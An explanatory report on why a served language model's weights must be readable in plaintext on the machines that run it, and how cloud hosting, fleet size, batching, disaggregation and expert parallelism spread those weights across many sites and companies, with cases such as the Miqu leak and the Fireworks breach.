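# Inference serving and the exposure of deployed model weights

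## Why must a model's weights be readable on the machines that serve it?

A large language model consists of a long list of learned numbers, its weights, and a fixed set of instructions for computing with them. Training sets the weights over weeks or months, and afterwards they stay the same between requests. Inference serving means running the finished model to answer requests from users or other programs. This happens in data centres, on machines that the developer owns or rents. As long as the model is on offer, its weights stay in the memory of those machines in a form ready for arithmetic. Anyone who copies the weights and has suitable hardware can run the model.

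*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the nonprofit research organisation RAND, explains why someone would steal a model's weights. Training them reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen copy is cheap by comparison, and RAND put the computing cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief also needs the model's architecture, meaning the layout of its layers, but might infer that from the structure of the weights. No developer monitors or restricts what the stolen copy does. RAND counts one certain case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. It cites press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Weights that a developer has openly released do not need to be kept secret.

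### What the machine does with the weights

To produce a token, the machine turns the text so far into rows of numbers and sends them through the model's layers in order. Each layer multiplies them by large grids of weights and applies a few simpler functions. One trip through all the layers, called a forward pass, produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software uses the scores to pick a token, appends it to the text and starts the next pass. An answer of 500 tokens usually takes about 500 passes.

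The multiplications run on accelerators, chips built for this arithmetic, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Little memory fits on the computing chip itself, so the weights sit next to it in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips with a very wide connection to the processor. Two companies, Cerebras and Groq, tried to avoid HBM by filling large chips with fast on-chip memory. Language models soon outgrew the on-chip memory, and both companies had to add external memory, according to *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026).

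Ma and Patterson of Google divide inference into two phases. During prefill, the accelerator processes all the prompt's tokens together, and the speed of its arithmetic is often the limit. During decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, and memory is the limit. Patel and Singh (2026) explain in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* that the processor loads the weights, uses them once for one token, then has to load them again for the next, and its arithmetic units stand idle while it waits.

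Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta that much of the research below uses, has 8 billion weights, which take up 16 GB at 16 bits each. Nvidia's H100 accelerator reads its memory at 3.35 TB per second, according to *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Reading all the weights for each token takes just under 5 milliseconds, so a single user on that chip can get at most about 200 tokens a second, however fast the arithmetic is. If the chip had to fetch the weights from a flash card each time, at the 4 GB per second that Ma and Patterson list for such a card, every token would take four seconds.

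Operators ease the bottleneck by batching, so that one read of the weights serves many users' tokens. Many recent models also use a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many alternative blocks (256 in DeepSeek-V3) and each token passes through only a few of them. This reduces the amount of weight data read per token, but the choice of blocks changes from token to token, so all of them must stay in memory, as Patel and Singh note.

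### How many chips hold one copy

Take a model with a trillion weights, each stored in 8 bits, which is one byte. The arithmetic is short:

$$10^{12}\ \text{weights} \times 1\ \text{byte} = 1\ \text{TB} = 1{,}000\ \text{GB}.$$

NVIDIA's Rubin GPU, now in full production, has 288 GB of HBM. A replica, which is one complete running copy of the model, takes up 1,000 GB and therefore needs at least four of these chips. On the older H100, with 80 GB, it needs thirteen. The number of chips also depends on precision. The same model needs seven Rubin GPUs at 16 bits per weight and two at 4 bits.

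Four chips is the minimum. Together they hold 1,152 GB, which leaves 152 GB for everything besides the weights. Most of that goes to the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation at each step. By Patel and Singh's figures, a single conversation of 128,000 tokens takes 42.9 GB of cache on Llama 3 70B. If the trillion-weight model needed as much, the remaining memory would hold three such conversations. A company with many customers will use more chips per replica and run many replicas.

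The four chips are fast enough for the job. Each reads 19.2 TB per second, so together they can read the whole terabyte in about 13 milliseconds. Each chip holds only about a quarter of the model, so someone who read the memory of one chip would have an incomplete set of weights.

### Encryption at rest, in transit and in use

Encryption at rest protects a file in storage, so someone who steals the disk but lacks the key can't read it. Encryption in transit does the same for data crossing a network. Both are routine, and together they can protect the weights for most of their journey to an accelerator. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes a data centre with separate storage and computing zones joined by fast networks. An encrypted weights file can stay in the storage zone for months and still be encrypted when it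 crosses to the computing zone.

Weights stored on disk with ordinary encryption must be decrypted before the server can run the model. In the simplest arrangement, the server obtains the key from a key management service (a system that releases keys only under set rules), decrypts the file and writes the weights to the accelerator's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The accelerator needs the actual numbers to do arithmetic. If it has to multiply 0.37 by 1.92 and encryption has turned 0.37 into a random-looking string, the product is meaningless. Once the weights are loaded, encrypting the copy on disk doesn't stop an intruder who can read the memory, and the weights stay loaded for as long as the replica runs.

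Security engineers call data that is being processed "in use". *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security firm Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, states that the computation requires full access to the inputs, the outputs and the weights.

Confidential computing still requires plaintext weights, but it processes them in a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area whose memory the rest of the machine cannot read. The hardware signs a statement of which code is running there (attestation). Homomorphic encryption would remove the need for plaintext.

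### Computing on encrypted weights

In a homomorphic scheme, arithmetic on the encrypted numbers carries through to the numbers inside. Writing Enc for encryption and Dec for decryption, the scheme supplies special operations ⊕ and ⊗ such that

$$\text{Dec}(\text{Enc}(a)\oplus\text{Enc}(b)) \approx a+b, \qquad \text{Dec}(\text{Enc}(a)\otimes\text{Enc}(b)) \approx a\times b.$$

The machine doing the computation cannot read *a*, *b* or the result. The equality is approximate in CKKS, the scheme that the language-model systems below use. In 2009 the cryptographer Craig Gentry showed that such computation could continue indefinitely (recounted in Njungle, Jahns and Kinsy, *FHEON*, 2025). So a server could in principle run a model without being able to read its weights.

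Encrypted inference takes far more memory and computation than ordinary inference. Every number becomes part of a large polynomial, and *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) puts the memory needed for Llama 3 8B at 112 TB before compression, about 7,000 times the 16 GB of the plain weights. The CKKS encryption scheme offers only addition, multiplication and a shifting of positions, so programmers have to approximate a model's other functions with polynomials. Each multiplication also uses up part of a limited budget, and when the budget runs out, a step called bootstrapping has to restore it before the computation can continue.

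Bootstrapping takes up most of the computing time. In *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, Kanpak and Unat (2026) ran the whole generation loop under encryption for GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards. One bootstrap took 0.37 seconds on an H100, and each new token needed 1,072 of them, or about 395 seconds. Each token took 544 seconds in total, down from 4,715 before optimisation.

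Results for Llama 3 8B are better, though still far from usable. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation...* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports taking 366 seconds to process a 128-token prompt on one H100. Laterّ work by You and colleagues reduced this to 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. Output speed matters more for a chat service, and *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) reports just under 100 seconds per output token on an A100 GPU. Reading the unencrypted model's weights takes about 8 milliseconds on that chip, so the encrypted version is roughly 12,000 times slower. This rough estimate falls within the range given in *LLM-Redactor* (2026), which says homomorphic inference of full language models is 10,000 to 100,000 times slower than plaintext inference.

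Research is progressing too slowly to close such a gap soon. On the same Llama workload and hardware, the system from You et al. outperformed the one Jayashankar et al. had published eleven months earlier by a factor of at most 1.24.

A bigger limitation is that all of these systems encrypt the user's prompt but leave the weights unencrypted. They are designed to hide a customer's data from the company running the model, and Fan and colleagues list the server's weights among the things they do not protect. Encrypting the weights is a recognised alternative. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) describes it as the setting for a model owner who will not share the model with the server. Njungle and colleagues, who work on image classifiers, mention it as a possible extension but do not pursue it.

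Encrypting the weights and leaving the prompt readable would probably take even more computation and memory than encrypting only the prompt. The first layer would multiply plain inputs by encrypted weights and produce encrypted results, so from the second layer on, every product of activations and weights would have two encrypted factors. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) points out that such products take more computation than those with only one encrypted factor. Jayashankar and colleagues cut the memory footprint about a hundredfold by exploiting a regularity in the way plaintext weights are laid out in polynomials. Encrypted weights look random by design, so encrypting them would lose most of that saving. The answer would also be encrypted under the developer's key, and some trusted machine would have to decrypt it before the user could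 read it.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in June 2025 that homomorphic encryption was not mature enough for inference at the scale and speed that AI services require. Measurements published since then support this judgment. For now, a company that wants to serve a large model at normal speed must keep the weights in plaintext somewhere in the machine.

### Who and what is near the plaintext

The accelerator needs to read the weights, but people rarely do. RAND emphasizes that few uses of a model require free access to the full set of weights, so a company can put them behind interfaces that resist copying. This is difficult because many other people and pieces of equipment have some control over the same machine.

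An accelerator plugs into a host, an ordinary computer with its own processor, memory and operating system, and the weights commonly pass through the host on their way to the accelerator. The operator is the organisation that runs these machines, including its staff. It may be the model's developer or a cloud company that rents out the hardware. If it is a cloud company, the developer's software runs on equipment that the cloud company can open, reconfigure or switch off.

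A trust boundary is a line in a serving system where data or commands pass between components that different people control or that deserve different degrees of trust. A user's request crosses one when it enters the serving software. The trusted computing base is the set of components that could each expose the weights if they failed or were compromised. If a flaw in a host driver would let an intruder read the accelerator's memory, that driver is part of the trusted computing base, even if nobody chose to trust it.

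To steal the weights, an intruder who can read them must still exfiltrate them, which means copying them out of the protected system without permission. A large model's size helps the defender, since RAND expects a transfer of terabytes to be easier to notice or block than a small one. But customers expect the model to be online at all times, so the machines that hold the weights cannot simply be cut off from the outside world.

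### RAND's attack vectors and security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* supplies the vocabulary for much of the later work on this subject. Its researchers interviewed 32 people, including government security specialists, security staff at leading AI companies and experts on insider threats, and compiled 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting at the weights. Most are based on known attacks on digital systems. The list also includes vectors that most of the experts who commented thought new but likely, and vectors that several experts said had been used in real cases that are not public. The experts then estimated how feasible each vector would be for five classes of attacker. Each estimate is a rounded average, and most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, so the results are best read as informed judgement.

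RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, are based on the same five classes of attacker. Each level is a set of protective measures meant to stop one class and those below it.

| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state-backed and other highly capable organisations |
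| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The same intelligence agency can appear in both of the last two rows, depending on how much it is prepared to spend on this particular target. RAND describes its classes as thresholds on a continuum, so an attacker may well fall between two of them. The top two levels are for models with dangerous capabilities, whose theft could harm many people besides the developer.

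## How many machines, sites and companies hold a served model?

A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so a developer that wants to reach one of RAND's security levels has to reach it at every site that serves the model and at every company that runs the machines. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, are sold through three competing clouds.

### Who hosts Claude, GPT and Gemini

Anthropic published the prospectus for its planned share sale in October 2026. Its main cloud suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Between May and October it also signed deals with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of computing capacity through 2029. Anthropic runs its work on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, and it wrote its own software to assign jobs to chips and clouds.

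One company can own the machines that serve a model while another runs the model, and the arrangement varies between services. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers Claude through its model marketplace, Bedrock. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* explains that AWS processes Bedrock customers' data inside its own boundary. The newer Claude Platform on AWS uses the same customer accounts and billing, but Anthropic operates it, and AWS (2026) states that the data is processed outside the AWS security boundary. That boundary concerns control, so the machines outside it could still be in an Amazon building.

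Microsoft sells Claude through a service called Foundry. Anthropic operates the inference in the version that runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* quotes Nvidia about the hardware, which is Nvidia's GB300 GPUs. Google does more of the work itself, and lists provisioning, scaling, load balancing and failover among the tasks its cloud platform handles for Claude. API Evangelist's *Claude Platform on AWS* (2026) likewise classifies Amazon's Bedrock and Google's service as partner-operated and Foundry as Anthropic-operated.

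ChatAI's *Anthropic’s Claude Platform Is Now Fully Available on AWS* notes that OpenAI's GPT models are closely integrated into Azure and that Google sells its own Gemini models through its Vertex AI service. Google is both the developer and the cloud company for Gemini on Vertex AI, so one fewer outside company controls the machines.

| Model and service | Host company | Accelerators | Who administers the machines |
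|---|---|---|---|
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Probably Trainium, perhaps others | Amazon |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Unclear | Unclear | Anthropic runs the service |
| Claude on Google Cloud | Google | Probably TPUs | Google |
| Claude in Foundry, on Azure | Microsoft | Nvidia GB300 | Anthropic runs the inference, Microsoft the cloud beneath it |
| Anthropic's capacity at SpaceX | SpaceX | Nvidia GPUs | Unclear; SpaceX owns the GPUs |
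| Anthropic Direct (leases from September 2026) | Data-centre partners | Unclear | Partners manage the sites |
| GPT on Azure | Microsoft | Mostly Nvidia GPUs | Microsoft |
| Gemini on Vertex AI | Google | TPUs | Google |

The SpaceX and Anthropic Direct rows describe capacity that Anthropic can use for training as well as serving, and the split isn't public. Anthropic Direct is the company's plan to depend less on suppliers that also compete with it. Forlini reports that partners will secure the land and power and continue to manage the buildings, while Anthropic leases the computing capacity.

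The chips can also have a separate owner. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, an investor page that draws on press reports, describes a debt deal of roughly $36 billion in which a special-purpose company buys TPUs and leases them to Anthropic. The sites are reportedly in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. In such a deal, one company owns the chips, another may manage the building and a third runs the model.

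The number of sites is harder to establish than the number of companies, because a cloud region can appear on a price list without holding the weights. Anthropic offers Claude Platform on AWS in most of Amazon's commercial regions, but customers can choose only between "global" and US processing, so a request from São Paulo may well go to a replica on another continent. But some customers have to keep their data in one country, which requires a local copy. Anthropic offers country-specific deployment in Europe through all three partner clouds, according to its *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are*.

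A few copies run in places the developer can hardly inspect. In 2024 Microsoft put GPT-4 on an isolated cloud for US intelligence agencies, and since 2025 Google has offered Gemini for customers' own data centres. NVIDIA has published a design for running closed models on customers' premises using confidential computing.

### An estimate of the fleet

The leading developers don't usually publish how many replicas they run, but a rough estimate needs only three numbers. The first is how many tokens the company handles in a day. The others are how many tokens a busy replica handles in a second, and what share of that capacity is in use on average (the utilisation). A day has 86,400 seconds, so

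$$\text{replicas} = \frac{\text{tokens per day}}{86{,}400 \times \text{tokens per second per replica} \times \text{utilisation}}.$$

Fireworks AI, which serves mainly open models for other businesses, handles more than 40 trillion tokens a day, up from 15 trillion, according to Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan. A leading developer's daily total could be well above or below that.

The other inputs are assumptions. Take a replica that handles 50,000 tokens a second, counting both prompts and answers. Prompt tokens raise this figure a lot, since prefill is much faster per token than decode. Take a utilisation of 50%, since demand drops at night and operators keep some capacity spare. And let each replica be the trillion-weight model from the previous section on eight Rubin GPUs, twice the bare minimum, with four GPUs to a host. Then

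$$\frac{40\times10^{12}}{86{,}400\times 50{,}000\times 0.5}\approx 18{,}500\ \text{replicas},$$

which comes to about 37,000 hosts and 148,000 accelerators.

| Change to the assumptions | Replicas | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18,500 | 37,000 |
| 10 trillion tokens a day | 4,600 | 9,300 |
| 100 trillion tokens a day | 46,000 | 93,000 |
| 10,000 tokens a second per replica | 93,000 | 185,000 |
| 200,000 tokens a second per replica | 4,600 | 9,300 |
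| Utilisation of 25% | 37,000 | 74,000 |
| Utilisation of 80% | 11,600 | 23,000 |

Throughput affects the estimate most, and outsiders know least about it. It depends on the model's design, the length of the prompts and how much of each prompt the server has already processed and cached. If the errors in all three inputs push the estimate in the same direction, it could be as low as about 700 replicas or as high as about 460,000. The high estimate would require 3.7 million accelerators, which seems too many for one developer's serving fleet.

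Anthropic's chip count gives a second estimate. TechInformed's *Anthropic brings native Claude Platform into AWS accounts* reports that the company uses more than a million Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude. If half of them serve, and each replica takes 16 chips, that makes about 31,000 replicas, before counting any TPUs or GPUs. Since "half" is a guess, the agreement with the first estimate is partly luck, but tens of thousands of replicas looks like the right order of magnitude for a company of that size.

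This total covers every model the company serves. Small, cheap models probably carry much of the traffic, and a thief would mostly want the flagship. If the flagship handles a quarter of the 40 trillion tokens, it would have 4,600 replicas (the 10 trillion row), each a complete copy of the model.

A single very large campus could house all 148,000 accelerators, so capacity alone doesn't explain why a model ends up at so many sites and companies. Speed, price and customers' demands about location explain much of the spread.

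### Is serving the widest exposure?

Training also puts weights on machines, and a training run can occupy as many accelerators as a serving fleet. The trainers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at a given moment, so that a hardware failure doesn't erase weeks of work. Researchers then run experiments on the finished model or a late checkpoint.

Companies don't publish their access lists, so the comparison below rests mostly on what each kind of work requires.

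| | Machines | Operators | People with access | Freedom to run new code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving | Thousands to tens of thousands of hosts, for as long as the model is on sale | The developer and several cloud companies | Few need to read the weights, but many administer the machines | Low |
| Training | Up to tens of thousands of hosts, for weeks or months | Usually one or two | The training team and the site's staff | High |
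| Stored checkpoints | A few storage systems | Usually one or two | Storage administrators and anyone with permission to read the files | None needed |
| Research | From one machine to a large cluster | Mostly the developer, often on rented machines | Possibly hundreds of researchers | Very high |

Serving spreads a model's weights across more companies than training or checkpoint storage does. At any one moment, the weights are on roughly the same number of machines in serving as in training, but training ends. Training also tends to stay at one site or a few, because the chips exchange data constantly and long distances slow them down. Checkpoints are held in the fewest places, but a thief might prefer them because the whole model is stored as a set of files and doesn't have to be pieced together from the memory of eight chips.

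The last two columns are evidence against the claim. A serving machine runs the same program all day, taking in text and producing tokens. Engineers can review that program once, sign it and block everything else. Nobody needs to log in and look at the weights, and outside users have no legitimate way to request them. RAND bases its case for copy-resistant interfaces on these features of serving.

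Someone studying how a model represents a concept has to load the weights into a program that nobody has run before, change some of them, save the result and try again the next day with different code. Anyone who can do that can also write the weights to a file. A security team could forbid unreviewed code, but that would slow down the people whose work makes the company competitive. If a monitoring system detects a researcher copying a terabyte of weights to another machine, the copy may be part of routine work.

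Lab habits have made this worse. Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry group working towards SL5, said in the talk *Security* that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops. A laptop that leaves the building is a worse place to keep weights than any of the 37,000 hosts in the estimate. Thiergart expected the practice to become less common, and it may have done so since.

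The number of hosts is a poor measure of risk anyway. Hosts in the same fleet run the same software, so a flaw that opens one of them opens them all, and a remote intruder needs only one. The 37,000th host barely changes that intruder's prospects. Extra companies and sites matter more, because their staff, guards and networks can fail separately. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of six companies has an independent 1% chance per year of letting the weights out. The chance that at least one does so is

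$$1 - 0.99^{6} \approx 5.9\%.$$

Serving exposes weights to people outside the developer's control, which is the better reason to worry about it. Research also exposes weights to many people, but most of them work for the developer, which can vet them, monitor their machines and change the rules at short notice. It has no such power over the employees and contractors of four cloud companies. Even where Anthropic runs the inference, as on Azure, Microsoft controls the building and the underlying cloud software.

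"Fixed code" also overstates the stability of serving software a little, since operators update it often. A company that serves on four families of chips has to maintain a version for each, with different drivers and compilers. Engineers sometimes need to look inside a live system to find out why it's failing. The service also has to stay connected to customers at all hours, which a research cluster doesn't. Thiergart listed whether inference could continue at all at SL5 as an open question.

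So the claim holds for companies and sites, but probably not for people and code. A developer worried about its own staff should start with research access. If it is worried about a state that can recruit a technician at a cloud company, serving gives that state more companies and sites where it could try.

### Known leaks and thefts

A Mistral model known as "Miqu" is the clearest public case of a company sharing weights more widely and then having them leak. Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted the files on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and a link appeared on the message board 4chan the same day. On one benchmark the model came close to GPT-4, the leader at the time. People guessed that the name stood for "Mistral quantized", meaning a version with its weights stored at lower precision.

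Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak on X within days. He blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers", as quoted in VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. Mensch described the model as an old one, retrained from Meta's Llama 2, that Mistral had "distributed quite openly". The company had watermarked the copy, which may help to trace a leak. Mensch left a comment suggesting that the poster consider giving credit, but didn't ask for the files to be taken down.

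The customer already had the files and one of its employees posted them, so nobody had to break into a server. The 2023 Meta leak was similar because Meta had been sending the weights to approved researchers. Both cases are more relevant to the companies in the table of hosts, some of which must have the weights to serve the model. They are weak evidence about customers who can only send prompts to Claude or GPT, because those customers never receive the weights.

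The nearest recent case to a theft from a serving company happened at Fireworks in October 2026. On 6 October the company found someone misusing its internal credentials. On 24 October an attacker got into its development machines through the outside cloud provider that hosted them (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). Fireworks at first had no evidence that anyone had accessed customers' models. On 9 November it added that the attacker had accessed secrets, datasets and "incomplete model weights" for a limited set of accounts (David, 2026, *Fireworks AI Breach*).

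"Incomplete" could mean parts of finished models or models still in training. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, a report by 杨 (2026) on the Chinese news site DoNews, takes it to mean unfinished models and adds that Fireworks had no evidence of a leak of prompts, outputs or other inference traffic. Nothing published shows that the weights came from machines serving customers. The attackers seem to have been after something other than weights, since Fireworks linked them to a criminal group that resells stolen access to language models. The second break-in still illustrates the problem with a long chain of companies, because customers had trusted Fireworks, which had trusted a cloud provider, and the attacker came in through that provider. The attacker also reached development machines, which is consistent with the concern about research.

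As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public case of anyone taking a closed model's weights from the machines that served it. This is only mildly reassuring. Copying leaves the original in place, so the victim may never notice, and a spy agency that succeeded would have good reason to keep quiet.

Distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers, can copy some of the original's abilities without access to its weights. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA warned that six China-based AI firms had run large-scale distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and xAI's Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

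## Why does cheap, fast serving spread the weights?

A developer could put its whole serving fleet on one guarded campus, where the weights would probably be safer. The reasons not to are mostly economic. Techniques that make tokens cheap tend to favour a few large deployments, but local rules, a shortage of chips, and the need for fast replies and quick start-up lead developers to put the weights in more places.

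AI prices are falling quickly, which puts pressure on companies to serve their models efficiently. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks and found that it fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 needed about 30 cents a question to score 75% on a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, a newer model did as well for 0.04 cents. The estimate depends heavily on the benchmark, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year. Part of the fall presumably comes from better models, and investor subsidies may explain some of the rest. Even so, a company whose serving costs don't fall will soon charge far more than its rivals for the same work.

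### Batching

*SnowballCost* (2026) measured how much throughput an operator gains when one read of the weights serves many users, using a model with 7 billion weights on four Nvidia A800s. The server produced 175 tokens a second with one request at a time and 7,380 with 64 at once, or 42 times as many. Each of the 64 users got about 115 tokens a second, a third fewer than a lone user. For answers of 32,000 tokens, the gain fell to 22.5 times because the server has to read each conversation's key-value cache separately.

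So batching reduces the number of copies. Without it, the operator would need about 42 replicas to match that one. But batching only works when many requests arrive together, which is a reason to send traffic to a few busy replicas. A mixture-of-experts model needs even more simultaneous users, because their tokens use different experts. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains that DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion weights for one token but may need close to all 671 billion for a large batch.

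Customers who want fast replies take up more hardware because their requests run in smaller batches, which finish each step sooner. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) works out this trade-off in detail. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* reports a peak of 1,376 tokens a second per chip. That falls to 74 if every user must get 50 tokens a second, and to 26 if every user must get 100, so doubling each user's speed takes almost three times as many chips. Spreading one small model over more chips doesn't help much. In the *SnowballCost* tests, eight GPUs produced a single answer only 2.66 times as fast as one. A company that sells a premium fast service will run more replicas for the same number of tokens.

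### Separate machines for prompts and answers

Prefill needs arithmetic and decode needs memory bandwidth. When one machine does both, a long prompt can delay every answer in progress. Many operators therefore keep two pools of machines. The first processes the prompt and sends the resulting key-value cache over the network to the second, which generates the answer. *Not All Prefills Are Equal* (2026) describes this as the industry standard and lists DeepSeek and Google's Gemini among its users. DeepSeek confirms its own use in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025).

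The reported savings are large but hard to compare. Sisodia (2026) collects several in *From Inference Engine to Inference Control Plane*. The Splitwise system reached 1.4 times the throughput at 20% lower cost, and DistServe served up to 7.4 times as many requests within its time limits. Sisodia adds that separation doesn't raise throughput by itself and that the gains also depend on pool sizes, routing and the network.

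Splitting prefill and decode helps most when prompts are long and answers are short. *Towards Load-Aware Prefill Deflection for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) uses traces from a large commercial service where the median request had about 70 prompt tokens for every output token. Nvidia recommends separate pools above a ratio of 8 to 1. Reasoning models can fall below that ratio because they generate long chains of intermediate text. *Reasoning Language Model Inference Serving Unveiled* (2025) found that one prefill machine paired with one decode machine served such models worse than two ordinary machines, because the prefill machine was mostly idle.

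The prefill and decode pools each need a complete copy of the model, so the smallest possible deployment now has two copies instead of one. At larger scale the difference mostly disappears. *ISER-MoE* (2026) ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 56 GPUs in a single rack, with five prefill groups of eight and one decode group of 16. That makes six complete copies, compared with seven if the GPUs had been in groups of eight that each handled both prefill and decode.

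*When Does Disaggregation Pay?* (2026) simulates a finer split, in which the attention layers (which relate each token to earlier ones) and the remaining layers run on separate pools of machines. A thief who took over one pool would get only some of the layers. Operators would adopt this design for its efficiency, with the security benefit as a side effect.

### One model across hundreds of chips

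Expert parallelism divides a copy of the model much further. Each chip holds one or a few of the experts in a mixture-of-experts model, and tokens travel over the network to the chips that hold their experts. Each chip then reads few weights and uses them on many tokens.

*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes a test with DeepSeek-R1 on 256 Huawei accelerators, each made of two chips. One decode replica used 160 accelerators, or 320 chips, and most of those chips held a single expert from each layer. Six prefill replicas used 16 accelerators each. The system therefore held seven complete copies of the weights, not counting caches.

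How much of the model sits on one chip follows from DeepSeek's published dimensions. The model has 671 billion weights, and a token uses 37 billion of them, passing through 8 of the 256 experts in a layer. Let *E* be the weights in those experts and *S* all the others. Then

$$S+E=671,\qquad S+\tfrac{8}{256}E=37,$$

which gives *E* ≈ 654 billion and *S* ≈ 17 billion. A decode chip holds 1/256 of *E*, about 2.6 billion weights, plus at most all of *S*. That comes to 3% of the model or less. A decode host has 16 such chips and holds about 9%. A prefill replica covers only two hosts, so each of those holds slightly more than half. An intruder limited to one machine would do far better to pick a prefill machine.

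The savings are considerable. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) combined both techniques on 96 H100s in 12 servers. Each server handled 52,300 prompt tokens or 22,300 output tokens a second. Output cost $0.20 per million tokens, about a fifth of what DeepSeek charged for its own service.

Such a deployment also needs a lot of traffic. The Huawei decode replica processes up to about 30,000 tokens per step, and a small region may never have enough users to fill it. Expert parallelism therefore favours large sites with few complete copies. Operators still duplicate the busiest experts, so a small part of the weights is stored more than once. In the *ISER-MoE* tests, this duplication raised throughput by less than 2%.

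Splitting the model across machines gives little protection against someone who gets into the software they all run. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who controls 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each.

### Keeping weights ready for new replicas

Demand rises and falls during the day, and an operator who can start replicas quickly can keep fewer of them running. Loading the weights delays each start. At the 2.5 GB per second that the Huawei paper assumes for cloud storage, loading the 671 GB of DeepSeek-R1 takes over five minutes. If eight replicas load at once from the same storage, each takes about 43 minutes. A replica whose weights are already in the hosts' ordinary memory starts in about five seconds. These times are illustrative calculations, but they show why operators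 cache the weights.

A separate cache for each replica would put eight copies of the weights in host memory, in addition to those in the accelerators. The copies in host memory would stay there even when no model was running. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* instead proposes a single copy spread across the memory of all the hosts, which also cuts the first load to about 320 seconds.

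The shared cache has fewer copies, but more machines can read each copy in full, because any replica has to be able to fetch every block of its model. If the cache holds eight models, any replica can also switch to another in about five seconds, so a machine that has been serving a small model can start serving the flagship. Unless the operator restricts which machines may request which model, an attacker who takes over one machine could request the full set of weights. This would undo most of the protection that the 3% figure seems to offer.

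Scaling down can also put weights at risk when the freed servers move to other work. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces figures DeepSeek published for one day in February 2025, when its two main models occupied an average of 226.75 servers and a peak of 278, each with eight GPUs. At night DeepSeek moved some of the servers to research and training. This makes good use of expensive hardware, but a machine that has just held served weights then runs new code written by researchers. Guo and Tomlinson warn that if an accelerator's memory isn't properly cleared between jobs, the next user may be able to read what is left.

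Separate prefill and decode pools reduce the need for these changes, since the operator can enlarge one without changing the other. *DualScale* (2026) notes that reconfiguring a running service has high overhead, which limits how closely any fleet can follow demand.

### Regions, clouds and types of chip

Light in a fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so the round trip for a user 16,000 km from the servers takes at least 160 milliseconds. In one of the *SnowballCost* tests, a model with 72 billion weights typically produced its first token after 0.12 seconds and finished its answer after 11.7 seconds. Adding 160 milliseconds would more than double the wait for the first token but lengthen the whole answer by only 1.4%. Someone typing questions into a chat window would hardly notice. The delay matters more for spoken conversation, and for an agent that makes 50 short calls in a row,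 which would lose eight seconds.

Rules about where data may go are a stronger reason to make local copies of a model. Guo and Tomlinson say data-centre operators must satisfy rules that include European privacy law, American health-privacy law and government security requirements, and need detailed records of where data resides. These rules protect customers' data, but a local copy made to satisfy them adds another place where the developer's weights are readable.

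AI companies rent from several clouds largely to get enough computing capacity. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending is growing fourfold a year. A company growing that fast probably has to take capacity wherever it can find it. Price also matters, and SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* puts the cost of a million tokens at $0.34 on machines rented at the largest clouds' rates and $0.58 at retail rates.

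The cheapest machines are often those that the cloud can take back at short notice. *ShuntServe* (2026) serves models on a mixture of these machines. This is a sensible way to save money with an open model, but a developer with secret weights would have to be sure that none remained on a machine before the next customer got it.

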